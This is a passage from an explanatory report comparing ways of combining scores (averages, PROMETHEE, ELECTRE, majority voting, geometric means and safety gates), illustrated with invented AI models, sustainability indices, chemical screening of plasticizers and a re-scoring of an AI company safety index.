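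An option's leaving flow is the sum of the degrees to which it is preferred to each other option, and its entering flow is the sum of the degrees to which each other option is preferred to it. PROMETHEE II ranks the options by net flow, which is the leaving flow minus the entering flow. With only two models, P has a net flow of 0.275 and Q has −0.275, so P ranks first.

P wins because the preference function counts a 40-point safety deficit as if it were 20 points. The lead in overall preference depends heavily on where the function reaches 1:

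| Gap at which preference reaches 1 | P over Q | Q over P |
|---|---|---|
| 10 points | 0.75 | 0.25 |
| 20 points | 0.525 | 0.25 |
| 40 points | 0.2625 | 0.25 |
| 100 points | 0.105 | 0.10 |

With the cap at 10 points, every lead in the example counts as one full vote, and P wins three to one. At 40 points or more, no lead exceeds the cap, so PROMETHEE gives the same ranking as the plain average and allows the same full offsetting. P wins at every setting, but lowering the cap to 20 or 10 points increases its overall margin, because the lower cap takes more off Q's one big lead than off P's three smaller leads combined.

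Without a veto, a project can rank highly despite a very low security level, as an example from Brans and colleagues shows. They rank six hydroelectric power station projects on six equally weighted criteria, one of which is security level. One project has a security level of 1, while the others range from 5 to 10. It also has the lowest power output and the highest maintenance cost, but it is the cheapest to build and requires evacuating the fewest villages. It comes second in the full ranking.

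PROMETHEE I is more cautious. It puts one option above another only if the first option's leaving flow is at least as high and its entering flow is at least as low. In the power station example, the second project has a higher leaving flow than most projects, but also a higher entering flow, so PROMETHEE I treats it as incomparable to all four projects it ranked above in the full ranking. Brans and colleagues recognise that the partial ranking contains more realistic information. The partial ranking can't help when P and Q are the only options, though, because each one's leaving flow is then the other's entering flow.

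Researchers disagree about whether PROMETHEE is non-compensatory. Greco and colleagues use it to build indicators they call non-compensatory, on the grounds that its net flow generalises the Borda count, a voting rule that gives an option a point for every rival it beats in each voter's ranking. da Silva Vieira and colleagues class it as partially compensatory and note that a single criterion can't block a result. "Partially compensatory" fits better here, since some preference functions turn PROMETHEE into an average.

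### Majority rules ignore how deep a deficit is

The simplest outranking rules use only the order of the scores. The Marquis de Condorcet, an eighteenth-century French mathematician, proposed comparing candidates in pairs and preferring the one that more voters rank higher. If each criterion counts as one voter, P beats Q by three to one.

With more than two models, analysts need a way to turn these contests into a ranking. Copeland's rule scores each model by the number of rivals it beats minus the number that beat it. The Kemeny rule, also called Kemeny–Young, picks, from all possible rankings, the one that agrees with the most individual comparisons, each between two models on one criterion. Munda and Nardo's sustainability work, discussed in the next section, builds on this rule. With only P and Q, both rules put P first.

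Pairwise majority is non-compensatory in Fishburn's ordinal sense, but the first section showed that P still wins under this rule after its misuse resistance falls from 30 to 0. The next table compares that result with those of the other rules, using the same settings as before.

| Rule | P's misuse resistance is 30 | P's misuse resistance is 0 |
|---|---|---|
| Plain average | P first, 71.25 to 70.75 | Q first, 70.75 to 63.75 |
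| Pairwise majority | P first, 3 to 1 | P first, 3 to 1 |
| PROMETHEE, full preference at 20 points | P first, 0.525 to 0.25 | P first, 0.525 to 0.25 |
| ELECTRE, veto at 30 points | Incomparable | Incomparable |

Of the four rules, only the average gives a different answer when P's safety score collapses. It allows full offsetting, but a larger deficit lowers P's average further. Under majority voting, P has already lost the misuse vote, so a larger deficit has no further effect. The same is true of PROMETHEE once the deficit passes its cap. ELECTRE's veto has already stopped P from winning, and without it P would outrank Q in both columns.

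The defenders of ELECTRE are right that its weights work as votes, not as rates of exchange between criteria, but this alone doesn't stop criteria with strong scores from outvoting one with a disastrous score. Figueira, Greco and colleagues write that their methods "do not allow for compensation of performances among criteria". That is too strong, and the accurate statement is their weaker one a little later, that the kind of compensation in their example doesn't occur "in a systematic way".

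### Cycles, and what Arrow's theorem says about criteria

Majority voting has another problem, which is that it may not produce a ranking at all. Add two invented models, S and T, to the comparison:

| | Capability | Misuse resistance | Honesty | Privacy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model P | 95 | 30 | 80 | 80 |
| Model Q | 75 | 70 | 70 | 68 |
| Model S | 65 | 60 | 90 | 60 |
| Model T | 55 | 50 | 85 | 90 |

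Model P beats Q on three of four criteria, Q beats S on three, S beats T on three, and T beats P on three. The other two pairs are tied. Copeland's rule gives all four models a score of zero. The Kemeny rule produces four equally good rankings, each with a different model at the top.

Cycles also occur in real data. Bouyssou and colleagues applied simple majority to the student's data on 14 cars and five criteria, and found a cycle that passed through every car. Requiring a majority of four criteria out of five removed all the cycles but left many more pairs undecided. When they weighted the criteria slightly unequally, a cycle remained at a concordance threshold of 0.60 but not at 0.65. Figueira, Greco and colleagues cite William Gehrlein's calculation that a Condorcet paradox has a 50 per cent chance of occurring with 25 voters and 11 candidates. Such calculations usually assume that voters'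 rankings are random. AI benchmarks often rank models similarly, so cycles among models are probably less common than that.

Kenneth Arrow's theorem explains why nobody has found a voting rule without some such defect. It applies when there are at least three options and a rule turns any set of individual rankings into a complete ranking without cycles. If the rule also puts A above B whenever every voter does, and orders A and B based only on how voters order those two, then it has a dictator, a single voter whose preferences the result always follows.

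When criteria replace voters, the dictator is a single criterion that settles every comparison in which it isn't tied. The lexicographic rule, the only rule that meets the conditions of Fishburn's theorem, is a dictatorship of this kind.

Every method in this section escapes by giving up one of Arrow's conditions. Simple majority gives up the guarantee of a ranking. ELECTRE's outranking relation also may contain cycles, and it leaves some pairs undecided. Copeland's rule and PROMETHEE II do produce a ranking, but the order of two models can depend on which others are in the table. (An average escapes in another way, by using the sizes of the scores, which Arrow's voters don't report.)

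A developer can easily exploit that dependence. Suppose it enters three nearly identical versions of Model T alongside P and Q. Each version beats P by three criteria to one and ties with Q. P's Copeland score drops to −2 and Q's is −1, so Q moves ahead even though neither model has changed. Under PROMETHEE with the settings used earlier, P's net flow falls to −0.29 and Q's rises to −0.09, which also reverses their order. The Kemeny rule keeps P ahead of Q in this case because no majority contradicts that order.

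ELECTRE's test of P against Q uses only the scores of P and Q, so other alternatives don't affect the result. Bouyssou and colleagues explain that the dependence on other alternatives arises later, when an analyst turns the pairwise results into a ranking. A scorecard that published only the pairwise results would avoid this problem but would not give an overall ranking.

### When "neither" is the right answer

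Most readers of a scorecard want to know which model is better, so "incomparable" can look like a failure to answer. Bouyssou and colleagues give two interpretations of this result. The options may be too different to compare, as with a Rolls-Royce and a small cheap car, or a cheaper project that carries more risk to human life and a more expensive one that carries less. Or there may be too little information to support a preference either way.

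Both readings could apply to P and Q. Q is much safer but clearly less capable, and four test scores are weak evidence of whether the difference matters for a particular use. A company that wants a chatbot for the public and a team that wants a coding tool for a closed network could reasonably choose differently. A ranking would give both the same answer, based on a half-point difference in averages or a three-to-one count.

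Incomparability also differs from a tie. Two models that differ by a point or two on everything are nearly interchangeable, so a ranking should put them side by side. Bouyssou and colleagues note that incomparable models can be far apart in a sensible ranking. Giving P and Q the same rank would therefore hide the difference that triggered the veto.

If P neither beats nor loses to Q, the two are incomparable, but that doesn't show whether P is safe enough to release. ELECTRE TRI, the variant for sorting, therefore compares each option with fixed reference profiles rather than with other options.

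### What the defenders reply

Figueira, Greco and colleagues list the main weaknesses of ELECTRE methods. The methods can't give each option a convincing score. Except in the sorting versions, the order of two options can depend on a third. Preferences can also be cyclic, with A preferred to B, B to C, and C to A.

They concede that anyone who needs a score should use a different method, but warn that scores are very fragile. The lack of a score is a drawback for a public scorecard, and may help to explain why da Silva Vieira and colleagues know of no official composite indicator that uses ELECTRE or PROMETHEE. However, ELECTRE can use data on their original scales. An evaluation report could combine percentages, letter grades and hours of expert effort without first converting them to one scale, which an average can't do.

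Proponents of outranking methods don't accept that circular preferences are always a fault. Suppose three models score 70, 66 and 62 on honesty, with an indifference threshold of 5 points. The first and second don't differ meaningfully, nor do the second and third, but the first and third may. Any method that allows for noise in this way will produce such patterns. As for cycles in strict preference, proponents say that one majority can favour A over B and another B over C without any majority favouring A over C, and that a method shouldn't hide this.

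Defenders of outranking methods treat rank reversal as a warning. If adding a third option changes the order of two others, they argue, the comparison between those two was never robust, and a weighted sum may produce a stable order that means little. This is a fair reply when an analyst is helping one client think through a decision. It is less convincing for a public scorecard, where developers choose which models to enter and readers see only the final order.

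The remaining objection is that the results depend on arbitrary thresholds. Brans and colleagues, who developed PROMETHEE, compared it with ELECTRE on 21 problems by randomly changing the thresholds by up to 20 per cent. The new complete rankings had an average correlation with the originals of 0.98 for PROMETHEE and between 0.94 and 0.95 for ELECTRE III. Neither method was very sensitive to the thresholds in these tests, though PROMETHEE was less so.

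Figueira, Greco and colleagues agree that the thresholds have no true values. They hold that the analyst and the decision-maker work them out together and should rely on conclusions that hold across a range of reasonable settings. For example, with indifference and preference thresholds of 5 and 15 points, P and Q are incomparable at any veto threshold below 40 points and any concordance threshold from 0.5 to 0.75. At a veto threshold of 40 or more, P outranks Q. The people running the scorecard therefore need to agree only on whether a 40-point deficit in misuse resistance is too much, not on an exact veto threshold.

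## What happened when sustainability assessments limited offsetting?

When researchers replaced the average with a rule that limits offsetting, the leaders of a sustainability ranking usually kept their places. Countries and regions with very uneven scores moved, sometimes a long way, but not always downward. In one comparison, two voting rules placed a country with the worst environmental scores higher than the average did. People who assess chemicals have instead added a pass-or-fail check before the ranking, which deals more directly with dangerous failures. Nearly all of this evidence concerns rankings, and none of the researchers checked whether limiting offsetting made any country more sustainable.

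### Can a factory replace a forest?

The formulas reflect an ethical dispute about what a society may use up. Suppose a country clears a forest and spends the money on factories. Under what economists call weak sustainability, this is fine as long as the factories are worth at least as much as the forest, because produced capital, such as machines and buildings, can replace natural capital. Under strong sustainability, natural systems do some things that no factory can, so a country has to preserve them however rich it becomes.

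An arithmetic mean fits the weak view, since it lets income offset environmental damage at a constant rate. da Silva Vieira and colleagues start from the strong view, and from the idea that income can't fully make up for poor health or a lack of social ties. They derive two requirements from this. The lower a score falls, the more it should take to offset a further loss. And once a score crosses a critical limit, such as a planetary boundary or the minimum for a basic need, it should cap the overall result whatever the other scores are. The geometric mean meets the first requirement, but it meets the second only if crossing the limit sets the score to zero. A gate meets the second requirement but doesn't limit offsetting within the scores of countries that pass.

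da Silva Vieira and colleagues are frank that these requirements are ethical positions, which no authority has established, and that someone who accepts weak sustainability could reject them. Part of the disagreement is factual, because a treatment plant may or may not be able to do a wetland's work of cleaning water. But people who agreed on all the facts could still disagree about how much to risk on behalf of later generations, and no aggregation rule can settle that for them.

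### Munda's case against compensation

Giuseppe Munda, an economist at the Autonomous University of Barcelona, has argued for years that sustainability indices should stop averaging. Munda (2012), in *Beyond GDP*, begins with a point about language from the philosopher Peter Geach. A red book is red and is a book, but the meaning of "good" depends on the noun it describes. All cars are means of transport, yet a good car may be a bad means of transport in a historic city centre. Munda thinks the same applies to countries, which can have a good income and a bad environment without being good or bad as such. A single unit of measurement therefore makes sense only for a single objective. For example, calories are the right measure of a diet for someone who only wants to eat fewer of them, but not for someone who also cares about taste and cost.

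That explains why so much is lost in a single number, but it doesn't show that offsetting is wrong. People often trade taste against calories, and many would accept a slightly less tasty dinner to avoid a very fattening one.

Munda also objects that adding up scores requires "preferential independence". Roughly, how two countries compare on some indicators must not depend on the level of the remaining indicators. Two pollutants that do far more harm together than apart would break this condition, and Munda says that people who build indices rarely test for it. The objection is sound, but it isn't really about offsetting. It applies equally to the geometric mean, whose logarithm is a sum, and also to Munda's own alternative, a vote in which each indicator counts for one country or the other regardless of the rest.

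The most important argument here is ethical. Munda writes that in a hypothetical sustainability index that uses a weighted sum, "economic growth can always substitute any environmental destruction". Even within the environmental part of the index, clean air could make up for a loss of drinking water. Munda concludes that such complete compensation "might not be desirable".

Greco and colleagues discuss this example and agree that nobody would want these results. But they call the question of what counts as a non-compensatory index "rather delicate", even though many proposals carry the name. Fishburn's ordinal definition allows little but the lexicographic rule, so they loosen it to cover any index built from pairwise preferences, including preferences that come in degrees, and recommend PROMETHEE. They claim only that their approach has "moderated" full compensation. The approach also requires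 somebody to choose and justify a preference function and usually two thresholds for every indicator.

So the two sides agree about the hypothetical index but disagree about the remedy. Munda proposes the Kemeny rule, a form of pairwise voting. Under this rule, economic growth alone can't offset environmental destruction, but several good results together can still outweigh a terrible one. In Munda's example of three invented countries, the winner has the lowest unemployment, the least waste and the most equal incomes. It also has 80 robberies per 1,000 inhabitants, against 40 and 45 in the other two, and it would still win with 800.

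### Ranking 146 countries by vote

The largest trial of this rule used the 2005 Environmental Sustainability Index. Researchers at Yale and Columbia, working with the World Economic Forum and the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, combined 76 data sets into 21 indicators. They averaged these with equal weights to rank 146 countries on their ability to protect the environment over the coming decades. The methodological appendix also ranks the countries by the Kemeny rule, and *Non-Compensatory/Non-Linear Composite Indicators for Ranking Countries* (Munda and Nardo, 2009) later presented that ranking in full.

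According to Munda, 43 of the 146 countries moved by more than ten places, though none of those near the top did. The average change was eight places. The largest moves were these:

| Country | Rank by average | Rank by vote |
|---|---|---|
| Azerbaijan | 99 | 61 |
| Spain | 76 | 45 |
| Nigeria | 98 | 69 |
| Indonesia | 75 | 114 |
| Armenia | 44 | 79 |
| Ecuador | 51 | 78 |

Munda explains that countries such as Indonesia and Armenia fell because they did very badly on some indicators, while countries with less extreme scores rose. This explanation is incomplete, because a vote ignores how badly a country does on each indicator. If two countries have the same average and one has a few terrible scores, its other scores must be higher to make up for them, and those higher scores win votes. Replacing the average with a vote should therefore help a country with very low scores on a few indicators.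 Indonesia more likely fell because it trailed on many indicators, and big leads on a few others had raised its average.

Munda and Saisana (2010), in *Methodological considerations on regional sustainability assessment based on multicriteria and sensitivity analysis*, give an example that fits this reading. Region A scores 21, 1, 1 and 1 on four indicators, and region B scores 6 on all four. Both average 6, but the geometric mean of A is only 2.14. A vote across the indicators also favours B, the balanced region, by three to one.

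The uneven region can also win. If region A scores 1, 21, 21 and 21, and region B scores 16 on everything, their averages are again equal, but region A wins the vote by three to one. Model P also has one weak safety score and three strong ones, which is why it does well under voting rules.

### When dropping an indicator changes little

Munda and Saisana also tried the vote on 25 Mediterranean regions, 17 in Spain and four each in Italy and Greece. They used 29 environmental, social and economic indicators, weighting the three dimensions equally and the indicators within each dimension equally. They ranked the regions 30 times under each rule, once with all the indicators and 29 times with a different indicator left out. For every region, they recorded the gap between its best and worst rank.

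| | Vote | Average |
|---|---|---|
| Mean gap between best and worst rank | 3 | 7 |
| Largest gap | 10 (Tuscany) | 14 (Canary Islands) |
| Regions with a gap of 2 or less | 10 | 2 |
| Regions with a gap of 5 or more | 5 | 20 |

The vote was clearly more stable. Munda and Saisana blame the average's instability on offsetting and count the result as an argument for the vote. The argument is good when the choice of indicators is partly arbitrary, because a region shouldn't drop seven places just because an analyst left one out. The choice was partly arbitrary here, since the list included cement sales, hospital beds and the distance driven by trucks, and reasonable people could have drawn up a different one.

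Stability is less attractive when one of the indicators is critical, because a disastrous result loses only that indicator's vote, which here is worth 3 or 4 per cent of the total. If leaving out a test of misuse resistance hardly changes a ranking of AI models, a catastrophic result on that test probably won't change it much either. Stability also doesn't show that a ranking is right. Alphabetical order, for example, would stay the same whichever indicator was left out, because it doesn't depend on any of them.

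With all the indicators included, the rankings from the average and the vote had a rank correlation of 0.643, where 1 would mean the same order and 0 no relation. Ranks changed most in the middle of the table. Extremadura, a poor region in western Spain, was among the regions that did much better under the average than under the vote. Of the 17 Spanish regions, it came second on society and eighth on environment but last on economy, and it ranked 16th overall under the vote.

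Supporters of these methods seldom stress that a rule treating all criteria alike protects all of them, including income. In Extremadura, such a rule seems to have stopped good social results from making up for a weak economy, which was not what advocates of strong sustainability were asking for. In an AI scorecard, the same rule would limit how far good safety results could make up for weak coding. Protecting safety alone would require a rule that treats it differently from the other criteria.

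The vote didn't reduce richer regions' advantage, either. Regions with higher income per head tended to rank better on sustainability, with a correlation of 0.83. This is partly because income was one of the 29 indicators, and some of the others, such as employment and research spending, tend to rise with it.

Munda and Saisana chose the indicators for illustration and warn against drawing policy lessons from the results. They also note that a region could lead such a ranking and still be very far from sustainable, a common problem when a ranking is used where a grade is needed. The ranking also depended slightly on which regions were included. When they added the Italian and Greek regions, Catalonia overtook Navarra and Aragon overtook Murcia. The new regions had data on only 22 indicators, which may partly explain the changes.

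### Ten invented countries

With real data, it is hard to tell why a country's rank changes. In their July 2026 review, da Silva Vieira and colleagues avoid this problem by inventing ten countries, which they rank with 17 methods. The five indicators are carbon emissions, material consumption, life expectancy, education and income, each scaled from 0 for the worst country to 1 for the best. Two countries have deliberately extreme profiles. Country C has the worst score on both environmental indicators but does well on the rest. Country I has the best environmental scores and the worst life expectancy, education and income.

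Most of the methods gave similar rankings. Of the 16 alternatives to the arithmetic mean, 13 had a rank correlation with it between 0.88 and 0.99. The exceptions were PROMETHEE, at 0.75, and two methods that derive weights from the data, at 0.55 and 0.56. One of these two, principal component analysis, gives most weight to indicators that vary together. It gave the environmental indicators negative weights, so Country C came first.

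A correlation of 0.95 sounds reassuring, but eight of the ten countries have fairly ordinary profiles, and they dominate the figure. The two extreme countries are the ones for which anybody would want to limit offsetting in the first place. Their ranks under some of the methods were:

| Method | Weights | Country C | Country I |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic mean | Equal | 8th | 10th |
| Copeland and Kemeny | Equal | 6th | 10th |
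| Geometric mean | Equal | Joint last | Joint last |
| Minimum | Equal | Joint last | Joint last |
| Weighted sum | Half on environment | 10th | 8th |
| PROMETHEE | Half on environment | 9th | 5th |

The two voting rules ranked Country C two places higher than the plain average did, because it beats four of the other countries on three of the five indicators. PROMETHEE also raised Country I, from eighth under a weighted sum with the same weights to fifth, even though Country I has the worst health, education and income in the table.

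The geometric mean and the minimum both put the two extreme countries last, but this was somewhat accidental. The scale gives the worst country on each indicator a 0, so any country that comes last on any indicator gets a geometric mean of 0, even if its result is acceptable in absolute terms. Da Silva Vieira and colleagues recommend setting such limits explicitly instead of letting the scale determine them.

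Changing the weights mattered about as much as changing the aggregation rule. Moving from equal weights to half on the environment, while keeping the weighted sum, produced a rank correlation of 0.92 with the original ranking. Switching to the geometric mean, while keeping equal weights, produced 0.97. These figures come from ten fictitious countries, so they can only illustrate how the methods work, and da Silva Vieira and colleagues say that differences below about 0.1 shouldn't be interpreted. Still, a scorecard's designers could easily spend far more time on the aggregation rule than on the weights.

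### A test with two profiles

The review also includes a simple way to test an aggregation rule without real data. The tester makes up a balanced profile and a polarised one with the same arithmetic mean, scores both with the rule, and divides the polarised score by the balanced one. A result of 100 per cent means the rule allows full offsetting, while zero means it allows none, at least for that profile.

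In the review, the balanced country scores 0.4 on all five indicators. The polarised country scores 1 on the two environmental indicators and 0 on the three social ones, so its average is also 0.4. Among the rules tested, the adjusted Mazziotta–Pareto index takes the average and subtracts a penalty that grows with the spread of the scores. The multidimensional synthesis indicator allows less offsetting for countries that do worse overall.

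The zeros in the polarised profile make the test very severe, so the last column repeats it with a less extreme case. This column compares Model P, which scores 95, 30, 80 and 80, with a model that scores 71.25 on everything.

| Rule | Share kept by the polarised country | Share kept by Model P |
|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic mean | 100% | 100% |
| Mazziotta–Pareto index | 62% | 95% |
| Synthesis indicator | 46% | 95% |
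| Geometric mean | 0% | 92% |
| Harmonic mean | 0% | 82% |
| Minimum | 0% | 42% |

On the original test, the geometric mean looks as strict as the minimum. With Model P's scores, it is much closer to the arithmetic mean, and the three "partially compensatory" rules at the top of that range give almost the same result. People running a scorecard would therefore learn more from testing the rules on a polarised profile that resembles the failure they fear than on one full of zeros.

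Another limit of the test is that its result depends on where the scale starts. The Mazziotta–Pareto index normally runs from 70 to 130, and on that scale the polarised country keeps 90 per cent of its score instead of 62 per cent. The test also doesn't suit voting rules, because they don't score profiles individually. The tester can only compare the two profiles with each other, and the result then depends on whether the polarised one has more strong criteria than weak ones.

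da Silva Vieira and colleagues suggest publishing this test together with the range of ranks that each country gets under other defensible methods. If the ranges are narrow, they advise using the simplest transparent rule. If they are wide, the index's builders should report the ranges, explain the ethical reason for their choice of rule and keep the separate indicators in view.

### What official bodies use

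Several official indices limit offsetting in milder ways than ELECTRE and PROMETHEE do. Da Silva Vieira and colleagues know of no official index that uses either method. The UN's Human Development Index uses a geometric mean of health, education and income, and a newer version multiplies the result by a factor that shrinks as a country puts more pressure on the planet. Italian official statistics use the Mazziotta–Pareto index. All of these penalize weak scores more heavily, but one weak score can't rule out a good overall result unless it is a zero in the geometric mean.

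The European Commission's Resilience Dashboards convert each indicator into a percentile and take the median, so only the middle value counts. A country with percentiles of 90, 70, 60, 50 and 30 gets 60, and it would still get 60 if the 30 fell to 0. The median prevents a very high score from raising the result, but it also prevents a very low score from reducing it, as it would reduce an average.

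Official bodies use rules that don't allow offsetting when they classify people rather than rank countries. The European Union counts a person as at risk of poverty or social exclusion if any one of three conditions holds, even if the person does well on the other two. The UN's expert group on measures beyond GDP avoided the problem of offsetting in 2026 by proposing a dashboard of 31 indicators with no overall index, though it asked for work on headline figures to continue.

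This pattern makes some sense, because ranking countries doesn't involve forbidding anything. A rule that only discourages uneven results may therefore be good enough. Chemical regulators, who have to forbid things, have gone furthest with gates.

### A gate for plasticizers

European chemicals law treats certain hazards as grounds for action regardless of a substance's other merits. The European Commission has also recommended a voluntary framework called Safe and Sustainable by Design, which is meant to stop companies from replacing one harmful chemical with another. Shende and Popov (2026), in *A comparative analysis of MCDA methods for safe and sustainable by design*, tested methods for this framework on six plasticizers (additives that soften plastic). One was DEHP, a chemical already restricted by law that is toxic to reproduction and disrupts hormones. The other five were possible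 replacements.

The first method covers only hazards. It scores each hazard 1.0 for low concern, 0.6 for moderate, 0.25 for high and 0.1 for very high. It then combines some of these scores into groups that matter in law, such as the group for chemicals that persist in the environment, build up in living things and are toxic. The final score is the minimum across the groups, and any chemical at or below 0.17 counts as a "regrettable" substitute.

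DEHP is of very high concern for human toxicity, so it scores 0.1 on that criterion. The method multiplies this by two-thirds, so DEHP's final score is 0.067 and it fails. It would have failed anyway, because it is of high concern for persistence, build-up and toxicity to wildlife, and its score of 0.167 for that group is also below the cut-off.

The method allows some offsetting within a group. A chemical of very high concern for persistence and low concern for the other two properties gets a group score of 0.47 and passes comfortably. This is deliberate, because the law is about the combination of properties. A chemical that lasts for decades is a much smaller problem if it harms nothing than if it poisons fish. The minimum applies only between groups, where the designers thought that nothing should make up for a failure.

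The second method comes from case studies by the Joint Research Centre. It takes the minimum of three safety scores, for the chemical's hazards, its production and its use, each from 0 to 3. It then looks up the final level in a priority matrix, a table with the safety score on one side and environmental sustainability on the other. If the safety score is 0, the final level is 0 in every column. Shende and Popov report these results:

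| Plasticizer | Hazard score (pass above 0.17) | Level in the European matrix |
|---|---|---|
| DEHP | 0.067 | 0 |
| ATBC | 0.667 | 1 |
| DEHA | 0.578 | 1 |
| DEHT | 0.489 | 2 |
| ESBO | 0.667 | 2 |
| DINCH | 0.489 | 3 |

Both methods reject DEHP, but they give different results for the other chemicals. DINCH has the joint lowest hazard score of the five that pass, but it reaches the highest level in the matrix because it does best on environmental sustainability. Shende and Popov therefore recommend two stages, first a gate to remove chemicals that fail on safety and then a ranking of the rest on all relevant criteria. They consider fully compensatory methods "fundamentally unsuitable" as gates but accept them in the second stage, where a strong score can no longer offset a failure on safety.

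The advice is sensible, but this case is weak evidence for it. When Shende and Popov replaced the minimum with a plain average of the hazard groups, DEHP still failed and the order of the six chemicals stayed the same. DEHP did badly on all the hazards in the test, so it had no good score to offset the bad ones. None of the six had one grave hazard and an otherwise excellent record, and a proper trial would need such a chemical because it would pass under an average but fail under a gate.

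One case can't validate a method, and both researchers work for Ascend Technologies, a consultancy. They have published their code, so others can at least check the calculations. There is some broader evidence for the first method, which agreed with the criteria in European law for 97 to 100 per cent of the chemicals in earlier test sets. But its designers chose the two-thirds multiplier so that a chemical of high concern throughout a group would score just under the cut-off. The agreement shows that the method classifies chemicals much as the law does, but not whether the legal criteria are right.

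The plasticizers also show how much a gate can depend on a single measurement. ATBC and ESBO passed on safety in the main analysis. When Shende and Popov used the worst measured case of a plasticizer leaching into food, which involved mussels in oil, exposure was 2.25 times the reference value for ATBC and 24.4 times for ESBO. DEHT and DINCH did not change level, but ATBC and ESBO dropped to level 0, a problem that a company testing only milder foods would have missed.

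Methods also differ in how they treat a candidate that fails a threshold. One method that Shende and Popov review stops the assessment, so a failed chemical gets no score. da Silva Vieira and colleagues advise against this for countries, because a country that expects to rank badly might prefer to fail and avoid the comparison. They would instead keep a failing country in the table with the lowest score.

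The Joint Research Centre revised its framework in 2025, and the Commission adopted the new version in March 2026. It still puts safety first, but it relies less on the fixed matrix and more on dashboards, written reasons and openly stated uncertainty. Some of the software for applying the framework is designed to give no overall score, so experts weigh the remaining trade-offs.

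## How do current AI safety scorecards combine their scores?

Most AI safety scorecards average their results, so a good score can offset a bad one. None of the five in the table below sets a minimum for each criterion. Only Libra-Leaderboard, an early attempt from 2024, has a formula that deliberately limits this offsetting. It is also the only one that counts capability as a separate criterion.

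The AI Safety Index grades companies, as do the ratings by SaferAI, a non-profit that works on AI risk management. The other scorecards grade models or the products built on them. AILuminate comes from MLCommons, an association of companies and researchers that runs AI benchmarks, and preference sampling comes from MITRE, an American non-profit research organisation.

| Scorecard | What it scores | Does capability count? | How it combines results |
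|---|---|---|---|
| AI Safety Index | Companies' safety practices | Only in choosing the companies | Experts grade six domains, then a plain average |
| SaferAI's ratings | Companies' published safety policies | No | Weighted average |
| AILuminate | AI systems | No | Share of all responses that break the rules |
| Libra-Leaderboard | Models | Yes, as much as safety | Distance from a perfect score |
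| Preference sampling | Models | Not as a separate criterion | Share of random weightings under which a model comes first |

### Averaging six domains

The Future of Life Institute lets reviewers for its AI Safety Index choose their own weights within each domain, so a reviewer can give one terrible incident more weight than several good benchmark results. Reviewers may have done this with xAI, which got an F for current harms. They cited reports that its chatbot Grok had generated child sexual abuse material on a large scale, and that people had used it to make fake nude images of others, including minors.

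The institute then averages the reviewers' grades into a score for each domain, and averages the six domain scores into an overall score. An A is worth 4.0, a B 3.0, and so on down to 0 for an F. A point in one domain therefore counts as much as a point in any other. Anthropic has the highest overall score, 2.66, despite a D+ for existential safety, which covers preparation for extreme risks from future AI. If that D+ were a zero, Anthropic would still score about 2.4, ahead of OpenAI's 2.28.

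Averaging may also steer companies towards easy improvements. A company can publish a whistleblowing policy far sooner than it can work out how to control an AI system more capable than people, but a one-point gain counts the same in either domain. Still, progress in any domain raises the average. Meta rose from sixth place to fourth between the winter and summer editions, which seems worth showing even though the company has an F for existential safety.

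The institute considered capability only when choosing which companies to grade. It chose them partly by their models' rankings on a public leaderboard in April 2026, though it kept DeepSeek, which had no model in the top ten at the time.

### Re-scoring the index

The published letter grades allow a rough test of other aggregation rules. The calculations below are this reference's, not the institute's. Because the index grades company practice, they concern whether strength in one kind of safety work can offset weakness in another, not whether capability can offset weak safety.

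| Company | Risk assessment | Current harms | Safety frameworks | Existential safety | Governance | Information sharing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | B- | B- | D+ | B | B+ |
| OpenAI | C+ | C | C+ | D+ | C | B- |
| Google DeepMind | C+ | C | C | D | C- | B- |
| Meta | D+ | D- | C- | F | D+ | D+ |
| Z.ai | F | C- | D- | F | F | D |
| Alibaba Cloud | F | C- | D- | F | D- | D |
| xAI | D- | F | D | F | F | D |
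| DeepSeek | F | D- | F | F | F | D- |
| Mistral | F | F | F | F | F | D- |

The letters seem to round down, which limits what anyone can do with them. Anthropic's overall score of 2.66 falls just short of a B- (2.7) and appears as a C+, while xAI's 0.65 falls just short of a D- (0.7) and appears as an F. An F in a domain could therefore stand for anything from 0 to almost 0.7. (The report's text gives OpenAI a C+ for its 2.28, but its table gives a C, which fits the pattern.)

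The next table compares the published scores with the results of three other rules. "Votes" is Copeland's rule (rivals beaten minus rivals lost to), where each domain counts as one vote. The last column adds a veto, explained below.

| Company | Published score | Average of the letters | Lowest grade | Votes | Votes with a veto |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.66 | 2.55 | D+ | 8 | 8 |
| OpenAI | 2.28 | 2.10 | D+ | 6 | 6 |
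| Google DeepMind | 2.01 | 1.95 | D | 4 | 4 |
| Meta | 1.32 | 1.05 | F | 2 | 2 |
| Z.ai | 0.88 | 0.57 | F | −4 | −3 |
| Alibaba Cloud | 0.87 | 0.68 | F | −1 | −1 |
| xAI | 0.65 | 0.45 | F | −1 | −2 |
| DeepSeek | 0.47 | 0.23 | F | −6 | −6 |
| Mistral | 0.33 | 0.12 | F | −8 | −8 |

The top ranks hardly change, as in the sustainability rankings. Anthropic's letter grade is at least as high as every rival's in every domain, so no reasonable rule for combining the grades could rank it below any of them.

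The minimum rule gives Anthropic and OpenAI a D+, Google DeepMind a D and the other six companies an F. Existential safety is every company's lowest or joint-lowest grade, so each result is the company's existential safety grade and the other five domains have no effect. That may be the right message about the industry, but the rule would be a poor way to put pressure on Meta or Mistral, since neither could raise its result by improving in any other domain.

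Under voting, xAI beats Z.ai by two domains to one, although its published score is lower (0.65 to 0.88). xAI has slightly better grades on risk assessment (D- to F) and safety frameworks (D to D-), a much worse grade on current harms (F to C-), and the same grades on the rest. In the full count, xAI rises from seventh place to joint fifth. This is the weakness of Model P in a real scorecard, where two slightly better grades count for more than a failing one.

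Either of two assumptions would reverse xAI's win, though. If the hidden decimals put Z.ai ahead in all three tied domains, Z.ai wins by four domains to two. If a gap of a single grade step is too small to count, neither of xAI's domain wins counts, and Z.ai wins by one domain to none.

With a veto added, no company can beat another if it trails by more than 1.5 points on current harms. xAI trails Z.ai by 1.7, so its win becomes a draw. The veto alone doesn't move xAI down the table, though. xAI still finishes ahead overall, with −2 to Z.ai's −3, because Z.ai also loses to Alibaba Cloud by one domain to none.

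A lower veto threshold also affects companies higher in the ranking. Meta has a D- for current harms, a full point below Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud, and one reviewer cited a $375 million jury finding over children's safety. With a threshold of 0.9 points, Meta's wins over both companies become draws, and Alibaba Cloud ties with Meta for fourth place. A gate would be blunter than either veto, since it would apply whatever grades other companies got. A minimum of D- for current harms would fail xAI and Mistral, and a minimum of C- for existential safety would fail all nine companies.

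### Zeros that cost almost nothing

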